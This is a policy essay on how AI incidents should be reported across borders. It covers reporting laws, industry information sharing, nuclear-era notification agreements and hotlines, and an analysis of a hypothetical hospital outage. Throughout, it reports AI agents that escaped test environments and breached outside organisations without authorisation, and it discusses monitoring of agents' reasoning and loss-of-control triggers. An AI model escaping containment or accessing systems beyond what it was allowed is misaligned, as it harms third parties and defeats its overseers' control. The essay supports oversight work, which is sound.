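OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models gained access on June 18, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The company learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. Of the twelve weeks between access and notice, OpenAI was unaware of the incident for at least six, and it then took at least ten days to tell the government. An admission to parliament followed in October.

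OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it found its connection to the hack. It had strong reasons to act quickly, because Hugging Face had publicly announced the hack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. A company can delay more easily when the victim is not already looking for a culprit. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

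Australia and Germany are American allies. A company might hesitate longer before telling a rival government that its AI agents had been inside a public health system, and it would probably want Washington's advice first. Washington would then have to decide separately whether to send its own notice. But if Australian investigators had found the intrusion in July, Washington could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

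OpenAI has since tried to speed up detection. Its technical report describes new monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment about an event it had already studied closely. Its new response plan also covers who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline for doing so.

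### How rival companies responded

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. A company may find it easier to admit an incident after a rival has done so, because it no longer looks uniquely careless. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. KQED also points out that a company that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some.

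Competitors also put pressure on OpenAI. On July 24, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to disclose more. OpenAI published further details on July 28 and 29, though by then journalists were also questioning it and it was helping Hugging Face with its report.

The pauses came mainly from companies that had their own incidents. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training of the research model most responsible for the breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cyber tests and a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Both companies had their own problems to fix, so these measures are weak evidence that one company will slow down because another has had an incident.

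There is better evidence that rivals will match each other's promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of its most powerful models, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call and said OpenAI intended to bring outside evaluators into its development teams, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could help with detection and credibility because they would know its systems before an incident, whereas METR and Redwood had to reconstruct the July events afterwards.

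### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three main triggers: death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Mission Local also lists dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation.

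The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" of California's AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, and that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen it.

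Several other governments have set shorter deadlines. The table draws mostly on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese rules with American and European ones. The table's last row is a proposal for a national regime in the United States, from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025).

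| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorized access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception outside an evaluation | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
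| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding law |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens the developer's case that its system is safe for national security | 24 hours after discovery | Proposal |

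China treats AI incidents as a matter for its emergency services as well as its technology regulators. Zhang and colleagues describe a national plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious disease. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, developers should prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, respond quickly and review what happened. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

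The hospital outage shows the gaps in these rules. With no confirmed deaths or injuries, it might not count under SB 53. The EU's two-day deadline might not apply either, because the systems came back after nine hours, so the disruption was not irreversible. The outage would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. By then, two days would have passed since hour 72, during which ministers in B could have acted on their suspicions.

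A report to California also has to reach the federal government before it can help another country, and there is no comprehensive federal AI law to ensure that it does. The White House drew up a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, but it includes no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). For crisis communication, public reporting matters less than getting private reports to officials quickly.

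### The 24-hour proposal

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, setting out the evidence that it poses no unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technical user without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.

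The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. It would have the power to examine the system and the company's documents to find the cause, and to require all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses. Ortega takes these elements from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where companies also report near misses.

This trigger suits crisis communication better than SB 53's because officials would not have to wait for an injury. But the proposal covers only systems that companies have released to the public, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale in a version with more safeguards, so the breach might have counted as an incident if it weakened a claim about that version. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for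 internal models too, and the events of 2026 are a strong argument for requiring them to do so.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that defining reportable incidents broadly could bury serious incidents under minor ones. It also warns that short deadlines will produce unreliable reports if they assume a finished investigation. The argument is reasonable, though the Forum's members have an interest in it because they would have to file the reports. A government could address much of this concern by asking only for basic facts on the first day, such as what the system did, whether it is still running and how others can block it, and letting the company explain the cause later.

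A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the longest delays of 2026. Even with full compliance with a 24-hour rule, OpenAI could lawfully have told nobody about the Medicare incident until August. A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

### What companies share with one another

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats to and from advanced AI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft take part alongside the three developers already named. The forum claims that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its members. Outsiders have little evidence for checking that claim, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious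 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement works in detail.

The forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from reporting an incident to an authority or containing one in real time. Members exchange knowledge continuously to prevent future harm. The forum has no separate category for incidents, although a member could describe an escaped agent as a dangerous capability or report the weakness it used. Hugging Face, the victim, was not in the pilot, so even a prompt warning to the forum's members in July might not have reached it.

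OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the forum to share information that helps them detect when competitors, especially Chinese companies, try to copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Copying costs all three companies money, so each gains when another detects it. An incident at one of them, by contrast, may bring the others customers.

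In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether they have a direct line for incidents. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Common standards could settle what counts as an incident, but engineers would still need a contact they could reach at any hour.

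### Why a company might keep quiet

Executives discuss competition law more openly than any other obstacle. Lawyers have warned that coordination between the leading laboratories could count as restricting output, which U.S. antitrust law may forbid. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while Lehane thinks companies do not need one. The legal risk seems greater for a joint slowdown than for a warning about an escaped agent, because a warning does not limit what anyone sells. The forum already shares information under arrangements designed to comply with antitrust law, and an incident line could probably use similar ones without waiting for Congress.

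Liability is harder to deal with. A company that admits its agent broke into a hospital's supplier helps the hospital's lawyers build a case. The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information, and rules that keep voluntary sharing from automatically triggering a formal report. Under the EU code's narrower approach, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is a better model for a crisis because it protects reporting without excusing the negligence behind the incident. If the law also excused the negligence, a foreign victim would have less reason to trust the report.

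Developers also worry that a detailed notice would reveal trade secrets. Under the forum's agreement, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving defenses or testing models. A short exchange of identifiers, like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face, avoids much of this risk.

Restrictions on use offer less protection against a rival that only wants to look safer. An executive who learns of a competitor's incident in confidence can hint at it to customers without revealing technical details. InfoCom reports a different concern from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company. He argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Outside evaluators could pass on urgent warnings without leaving the decision to a competitor.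 The forum also plans to admit more developers.

The forum's pilot has no Chinese members, and its members have used it to guard against Chinese companies. An OpenAI engineer who needed to warn Z.ai about an escaped agent could not do so through the pilot and would have to find a personal contact at Z.ai or ask the two governments to pass on the message.

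## Notifying a rival state of one's own incident

If an OpenAI engineer's alert to Z.ai had to go through Washington and Beijing, the American government would be notifying China of an American incident. A hotline is a channel for such notifications, and a government that has one may choose not to use it. A notification differs from a warning, which concerns the other side's conduct, as when state B tells state A to stop an intrusion or face retaliation. Unlike an apology, a notification can state the facts without accepting blame. At hour 6 of the hypothetical hospital outage, A could tell B that an AI agent had escaped from a company's test network and which connections to block, and leave the question of fault for later.

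Governments give notice of some events in advance and of others afterwards. Notice of a missile test lets the other side recognize the launch as a test, while notice of an accident helps it limit the damage. Nobody planned the escape in the hospital case, so A could only have given notice afterwards.

### What the nuclear agreements require

The most developed rules concern nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) recounts how American and Soviet arms negotiators found that both sides worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each group produced an agreement, and the two governments signed both on the same day in September 1971.

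Two later agreements extended notification to accidents at nuclear plants and to missile tests. States adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) covers intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and ballistic missiles fired from submarines (SLBMs).

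| Agreement | Trigger | What the notice must contain | Deadline | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, Article 2 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | Not specified | Immediately | Incidents without that risk |
| 1971, Article 3 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of war between the two | Not specified | Immediately | Sightings without that risk |
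| 1971, Article 4 | A planned missile launch beyond national territory and toward the other side | Not specified | In advance | Launches that stay at home or head elsewhere |
| 1986 convention | An accident with an actual or likely release of radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people there | Nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location; then cause, size and expected course, as far as known | "Forthwith", with details to follow "promptly" | Accidents with no effects abroad, and accidents with nuclear weapons, for which notice is voluntary |
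| 1988 agreement | Any launch of an ICBM or SLBM | Planned date, launch area, impact area | At least 24 hours before | Other missiles; cancellations; delays within a four-day window |

The 1971 agreement leaves each government to judge whether it must report its own accident. A government that wants to hide one can decide that it poses no risk of nuclear war. Article 5 helps a little, because it lets either side ask about an unexplained nuclear incident. Article 2 also requires the government whose weapon is involved to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to shut the agent down.

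Unusually, Article 3 places a duty on whoever sees something strange, and a similar rule would suit the hospital case. B's cyber agency traced the hostile commands to servers in A at hour 6, when A's government knew nothing. If B had told A then, A's officials could have started calling companies up to 18 hours before the company came to them. But if A had ordered the intrusion, the message would have helped A hide the evidence.

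The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the best model for AI because it makes governments answerable for reporting accidents at private companies. It applies to facilities of the state and of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". It also allows for incomplete early information. A government need only report what it has at the time and may give an "assumed" cause, but it must send updates. Each state must keep a contact point available around the clock, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes notices on.

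The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on October 27, 1986, a month after states adopted it, because only three of them had to consent. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 133 parties, including four international organizations. But the convention sets no penalty for late notice, and a state can opt out of binding arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice when it joins.

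The 1988 agreement closed gaps in earlier rules. The 1971 agreement did not cover a missile fired within a country's own territory. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered launches into international waters, but the notice had to identify only the dangerous area, not the reason for the danger. The 1988 agreement covers every launch of the listed missiles, so nobody has to decide whether a particular test looks alarming. For a submarine launch, a government need only name a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay, so the other side knows to expect a missile without learning where the submarine is.

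Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals exchange these notices, and their staff contact each other every two hours to test the line. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, concede that it is hard to measure how much risk the centers reduce but argue that the centers have proved their worth. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 arms treaty with Russia, so she knows the centers well but is not a neutral judge. There is some evidence that Moscow values the notices too. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

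### Chernobyl: notice after discovery

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. On the morning of April 28, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away. Staff first suspected their own reactors, but wind patterns then pointed to the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television announced the accident at 9 p.m. that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion, in a statement of a few sentences. By then Western journalists were relying on rumor, and the news agency UPI reported an unconfirmed figure of 2,000 dead.

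The delay left neighboring countries less time to check food and milk and to advise people on how to protect themselves. It also led many foreigners to doubt later Soviet statements, even accurate ones. Secrecy was partly to blame, but in the first hours managers at the plant also told their superiors that the reactor was intact. The duty to notify "forthwith" would have done little during those hours, just as a government cannot report an escaped AI agent that its own companies have not recognized.

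Chernobyl is weak evidence that notice prevents conflict, because notice came late and the accident still brought no risk of war. Radioactive fallout was an implausible weapon, and the Soviet Union had plainly hurt itself most. The affected governments wanted information and had no reason to retaliate. A hospital outage caused by a foreign AI agent would be much easier to mistake for an attack.

### The Norwegian rocket: notice that went astray

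On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached Russia's early-warning radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects a Russian president with his commanders, for the first time. The rocket came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

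The 1988 agreement would not have helped, since Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a military missile. Norway had still given notice, as the agreement requires of the two nuclear powers. The Russian government failed to pass the notice on internally, which shows that a notice has to reach the people who will interpret the event. For an AI incident, these would be network defenders and intelligence analysts, who may be several offices away from the foreign ministry.

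The notice never reached the officers who needed it, so it cannot explain the calm outcome. The officers were watching a single rocket heading away from Russia, at a time when relations with Washington were fairly good. Some specialists on Russian nuclear forces think popular accounts exaggerate the danger. The same false alarm would have been more frightening during a crisis, when a surprise attack would have seemed more likely.

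### India's missile: restraint before notice

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that crossed into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on March 10. India acknowledged the accident only on March 11, calling it "deeply regrettable" and blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles or accidental launches.

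Pakistan had already held back for two days when India admitted firing a missile into its territory, so the admission cannot have caused that restraint. Better explanations are that the missile was unarmed, no second one followed, both countries had nuclear weapons, and a ceasefire along their disputed border in Kashmir had held for a year.

The admission may still have helped Pakistan's leaders defend their restraint afterwards, but it did not satisfy them. They demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The dismissals made India's claim of an accident more credible than a statement alone could, but they also changed its explanation from a technical malfunction to human error. India would not have needed this correction if its first statement had left the cause open.

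In all three cases, peace held even though the people who needed notice did not get it in time. That suggests notice is often unnecessary when the event is brief and both governments want to avoid war. An AI agent that keeps breaking into new systems is a harder case, because the injured side cannot just wait to see whether the attack is over, as it could after a single missile.

### When an AI incident should go abroad

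Any agreement on AI notices would need to define what triggers a notice. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. It uses "escalation" to mean passing a problem to a higher level, here from national to international handling. This has almost the opposite purpose from escalation in a conflict, so "referral" is a clearer term. The proposed procedure ends in one of three outcomes: a referral, an alert that shares information or offers support, or no international action.

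An official would work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident? If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while officials investigate.
2. Is the system within the scope of the rules? The researchers propose no excluded fields.
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft or escape of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads straight to referral.
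4. Does the incident share a cause with others? Officials would add up the harm from related incidents within about 30 days if the systems share technology, 60 days if people use them in similar ways, or 90 days if different models show the same behavior.
5. Has the harm reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, officials refer the case.
6. Is the harm spreading across borders in a way that needs international action? Confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough for referral.
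7. Does any permanent damage have consequences for other countries?
8. Did the world narrowly avoid severe harm from a weakness that other developers might share? This leads to an alert.

The idea of immediate triggers comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that the three AI triggers cover incidents that leave little time to act and in which no single party can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to find out what the thief does with it.

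Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible dimensions and left out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. This suits rivals, since one state could give notice and the other could act on it before either had determined whether the incident was an accident, negligence or an attack.

The researchers tested the criteria on ten documented cases.

| Incident | Result | Why |
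|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude | Referred | A clear AI role in attacks on several countries |
| Sexualized deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, about 6,700 an hour at their peak | Referred | Many small harms formed a severe pattern, with investigations in twelve jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Referred | Harm across several companies' products, presumed to cross borders because people use them worldwide |
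| Influence campaign funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Referred | Linked incidents in several countries |
| Disinformation planted to enter AI training data | Referred | Spread across borders and could not easily be reversed |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers found it before it caused much harm, but the potential harm was severe |
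| AI agent that defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but nobody had identified the operator or model |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discarded | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discarded | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada | Discarded | OpenAI allegedly failed to pass on troubling chats, but AI did not cause the shooting |

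Discarding the targeting systems in the test because they were military contradicted the criteria, which exclude no field. The researchers estimated the systems' harm at the highest level, and they suggest that such cases might need to go to another body. This is a serious gap for rivals, since an incident involving a military AI system is the one most likely to look like an attack.

The paper also gives two explanations of why the deepfake case qualified. One passage cites the combined severity of the images, while another says that the harm never reached Level 4 in any category and that its spread across borders was decisive. If the criteria can be read in two ways within the paper that proposes them, officials from rival states could certainly read them differently. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action. The test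 is also small and its cases were already public, so it shows how the criteria sort known incidents but not whether anyone would report a hidden one.

### The hospital outage under these criteria

At hour 1, A's engineers have seen odd traffic but do not know that the agent has escaped, so they have nothing to assess. By hour 6, they know it has escaped and have stopped some copies, but others may still be running, so they cannot confirm that they can shut the system down. The loss-of-control trigger therefore requires referral, even if nobody yet knows what happened at the hospitals.

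The answer may be weaker at hour 24. If the engineers have by then confirmed that every copy has stopped, the immediate trigger no longer applies. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether postponed operations and diverted ambulances, without confirmed deaths, amount to Level 4. The test for confirmed cross-border harm requires damage in at least two countries, but only B suffered any, and the harm has stopped spreading. If officials settle on Level 3 and find no permanent damage with effects beyond B, the case reaches the last criterion and probably produces only an alert, because people could easily have died and another developer could make the same mistake.

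A company could therefore weaken its duty to notify by waiting until it had regained control. To remove that incentive, the rules could base the duty on the incident's worst stage. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach to permanent damage, in which officials start from the worst case that fits the evidence and revise it later. The cross-border test should also count harm in one country caused by a system operated from another, since incidents between rivals ordinarily take that form.

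Even with a clear referral, A would not know whom to call, because the paper does not specify which institutions would be responsible. A duty to inform an international body would not by itself ensure that the message reached B's ministers.

### Why a government would report its own failure

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists incentives for disclosure among the unsolved problems of incident management. One reason, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that developers see most kinds of AI incident first but have the least incentive to report them. A government that learns of an incident from a developer must then decide whether to notify the rival state.

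A state (A) has reason to notify a rival (B) of its own incident because B may find out anyway, may treat silence as a sign of guilt, and may return the favor later. Let *q* be the chance that B will trace the incident to A without help, *s* the damage to A if B does so after A has kept quiet, and *r* the value to A of the notices B would send in return. A's expected loss from silence is then *qs* + *r*. If giving notice would cause A a loss of *n*, A should give it when *n* is less than *qs* + *r*.

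If *q* = 0.5, *s* = 10 and *r* = 1, A loses 6 by staying silent. If notifying its rival means losing 3 through exposed secrets, 2 through compensation claims and 2 through sanctions, the total is 7, so A stays silent. These numbers are invented, but they help show what each argument depends on.

A state has the most reason to expect discovery when the harm itself reveals its source. Sweden traced fallout from Chernobyl to the Soviet Union within a day of detecting it. An AI incident is easier to hide. If one causes a rival's hospitals to lose their records, the rival will notice the loss but may trace the commands no further than a rented server. OpenAI knew for at least ten days that its models had gained access to Australia's Medicare system before it told the government.

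A notice can also expose capabilities that B would not otherwise have learned about. B can tell from the intrusion itself that somebody can break into its networks. From A's message, B also learns that an AI agent did it without human direction, and which country has a company worth spying on. This risk is serious for a detailed technical report but much smaller for a short list of addresses to block, half of which B's engineers may already have seen in their own records.

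Silence does more damage once B has reason to expect a message. In the earlier calculation, silence raised B's estimate of an attack from 20% to about 35%, but only to 23% if A's companies often missed their own accidents. But if A admits the incident, its company might face compensation claims that B's investigators could never have proved alone.

Liability gives the state less reason to stay silent than it gives the company, because the company would pay most of the compensation, while the whole country would suffer if B retaliated. If the company's lawyers made the decision, the company would therefore notify B too rarely. A's government could make the decision instead, and it could help pay the claims if the alternative was a dangerous dispute.

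Reciprocity worked for missile launches partly because both superpowers tested missiles regularly, so each could expect to receive notices as well as send them. Reciprocity also encouraged one side to act first. In May 2010, The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that Washington would notify other countries of most ballistic missile tests and satellite launches, hoping that Russia would do the same. Russia had voluntarily given such notices for years.

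AI incidents may not be evenly split between rival states. The companies that disclosed escaped agents in the summer of 2026 were American. If Washington expected to send ten notices for every one it received from Beijing, it would gain little from an exchange, although the imbalance might reflect better disclosure rather than worse accidents. The recipient of a notice might also respond with sanctions, such as a ban on the company's products, which would teach the notifying state to keep quiet next time. The recipient has a reason to hold back only if it expects to need the other state's next warning more than it needs to punish this incident, and a government facing angry hospital patients may not look that far ahead.

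### Making notice cheaper

Rivals can change this calculation by agreeing in advance on what the recipient may do with a notice. Under a limited-use promise, B would agree not to present A's message in court or cite it as grounds for sanctions, but could still use whatever its own investigators found. The nuclear accident convention is a modest precedent, since it lets a government supply details in confidence. Aviation is another, because its rules for investigating crashes separate learning what happened from assigning blame.

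Such a promise depends on B's willingness to keep it, because no court has authority over both governments. B's ministers might break their word if the incident turned out to be worse than they had thought. The promise would not bind the hospitals' lawyers unless B passed a law. It also has to exclude false notices, because otherwise a government that had ordered an attack could report it as an accident and claim the protection.

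Keeping the message short is a more dependable remedy, because A does not have to trust B with information it leaves out. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers countries a shared list of 29 criteria. That length suits a regulator comparing incidents over several years, but nobody could complete the list by hour 6. A shorter template could combine parts of the nuclear agreements.

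| Field | What A might send at hour 6 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent has escaped from a company's test network. It has connected to the systems listed here. | Nature, time and location, in the 1986 convention |
| Current state | The company has stopped some copies. Others may still be running. | Expected course of the accident, 1986 |
| Protection | Block these addresses and replace these passwords. | Information for limiting harm abroad, 1986 |
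| Cause | Not yet known. | "Assumed or established" cause, 1986 |
| Next contact | An update will follow in four hours. This engineer can answer questions now. | Updates and permanent contact points, 1986 |
| Left out | The model's name and design, and how it found a way in. | The broad ocean areas of the 1988 agreement |

If this message halved the harm from exposed secrets in the earlier example, from 3 to 1.5, A would lose 5.5 by notifying B and 6 by staying silent. A would have a reason to send the message even if B promised nothing about claims or sanctions.

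Governments could agree on a notification template without a treaty. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could prepare protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which states could use in an emergency. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes a technical channel, set up beforehand, through which countries could exchange limited evidence before anyone publicly assigns blame.

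B could infer little about intent from a short notice. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same five lines, and might sacrifice a few servers to make the notice look helpful. The advice could still help B's engineers, but B's ministers would need the logs before they could rule out an attack. A could decide how much of the logs to release once the agent had stopped.

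## Hotlines and the US–China AI incident channel

At hour 6 of the hospital case, state A's five-line notice helps only if it reaches someone in state B who can act on it and who believes that A's government sent it. An embassy could carry the message, but its staff would have to find the right official at B's cyber agency, perhaps at three in the morning. Governments set up hotlines so that nobody has to search. A working hotline depends on six things:

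- Named endpoints: a particular office in each capital, with people on duty at all hours.
- Authority to speak: staff who can reach their leaders quickly, and messages that commit the government.
- Authentication: a way to tell a genuine message from a forgery.
- Translation: someone at the receiving end who can read the message correctly under pressure.
- A usage rule: a shared idea of which events call for a message, and how soon the other side should answer.
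- Regular tests: a routine that exposes a broken cable or an empty desk before a crisis.

A dialogue is a series of meetings at which officials discuss a subject. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to both a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents, but some news reports have treated them as the same thing.

### Why the Moscow–Washington line carried text

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and opened it on August 30. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline connected teleprinters, machines that typed out whatever an operator at the other end sent, rather than the red telephones shown in films. A cable carried the messages through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

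Text had several advantages over a telephone call. Leaders can consult advisers before sending a message, so they are less likely to say something rash. Translators make fewer mistakes with written text than interpreters do with live speech. Writing also gives both governments the same record to refer back to, and in 1963 engineers could encrypt it far more securely than speech. Voice cloning has since added another reason to prefer text, because officials should trust an encrypted message more than a familiar voice that software could imitate.

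The 1963 agreement covered most of what a hotline needs. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Through its embassy, each supplied the other with the coded tapes needed to read its messages, so no one without matching tapes could impersonate either government. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the recipient's staff translated. Operators tested the line every hour, the Americans with passages from authors such as Shakespeare. The rule on when to use the line was the loosest, because it reserved the line for emergencies without defining them.

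### The line in two Middle East wars

Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was the first leader to use the line in a crisis. He wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on the morning of June 5, 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors, and the two exchanged about 20 messages over six days. Four years of hourly tests had not exposed every weakness. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to have it connected to the White House. American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's first reply began "Comrade Kosygin", and the Soviets wondered whether he was making fun of them.

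On June 8, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked the ship by mistake. He added that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. Kosygin answered about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

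This is the best case for a hotline. Two days earlier, Egypt had falsely accused American aircraft of joining Israel's attacks, so Egyptian or Soviet officers could easily have misread American planes heading toward the Egyptian coast. Johnson's message addressed that risk, and Moscow could soon check it by watching what the planes did. The hotline probably reduced the danger, but nobody can show that it prevented a clash, because the Americans had also told the Soviet embassy and neither superpower wanted to enter the war.

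Kosygin used the same line to make a threat on June 10, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. If Israel did not stop, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Johnson's advisers checked the Russian original to make sure that "military" was translated correctly. Johnson sent the U.S. Sixth Fleet closer to Syria while his officials pressed Israel to stop, and he told Kosygin that a ceasefire was coming. It took effect that day. By then Israel had taken most of the territory it wanted, which may explain the ceasefire better than the leaders' messages do. But the line let Johnson explain what he was doing to end the fighting while he made a show of force.

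The two leaders used the line again in October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war. On October 23 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Richard Nixon replied that he would press Israel to comply. The fighting continued. The next night Brezhnev sent a far more dangerous message, in which he proposed a joint Soviet–American force and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read it over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. American officials raised the worldwide alert level of their forces before they replied. The crisis eased on October 25, after Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American troops. The hotline played little part in that, because the leaders had a trusted ambassador to communicate through.

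### The cyber line in 2016

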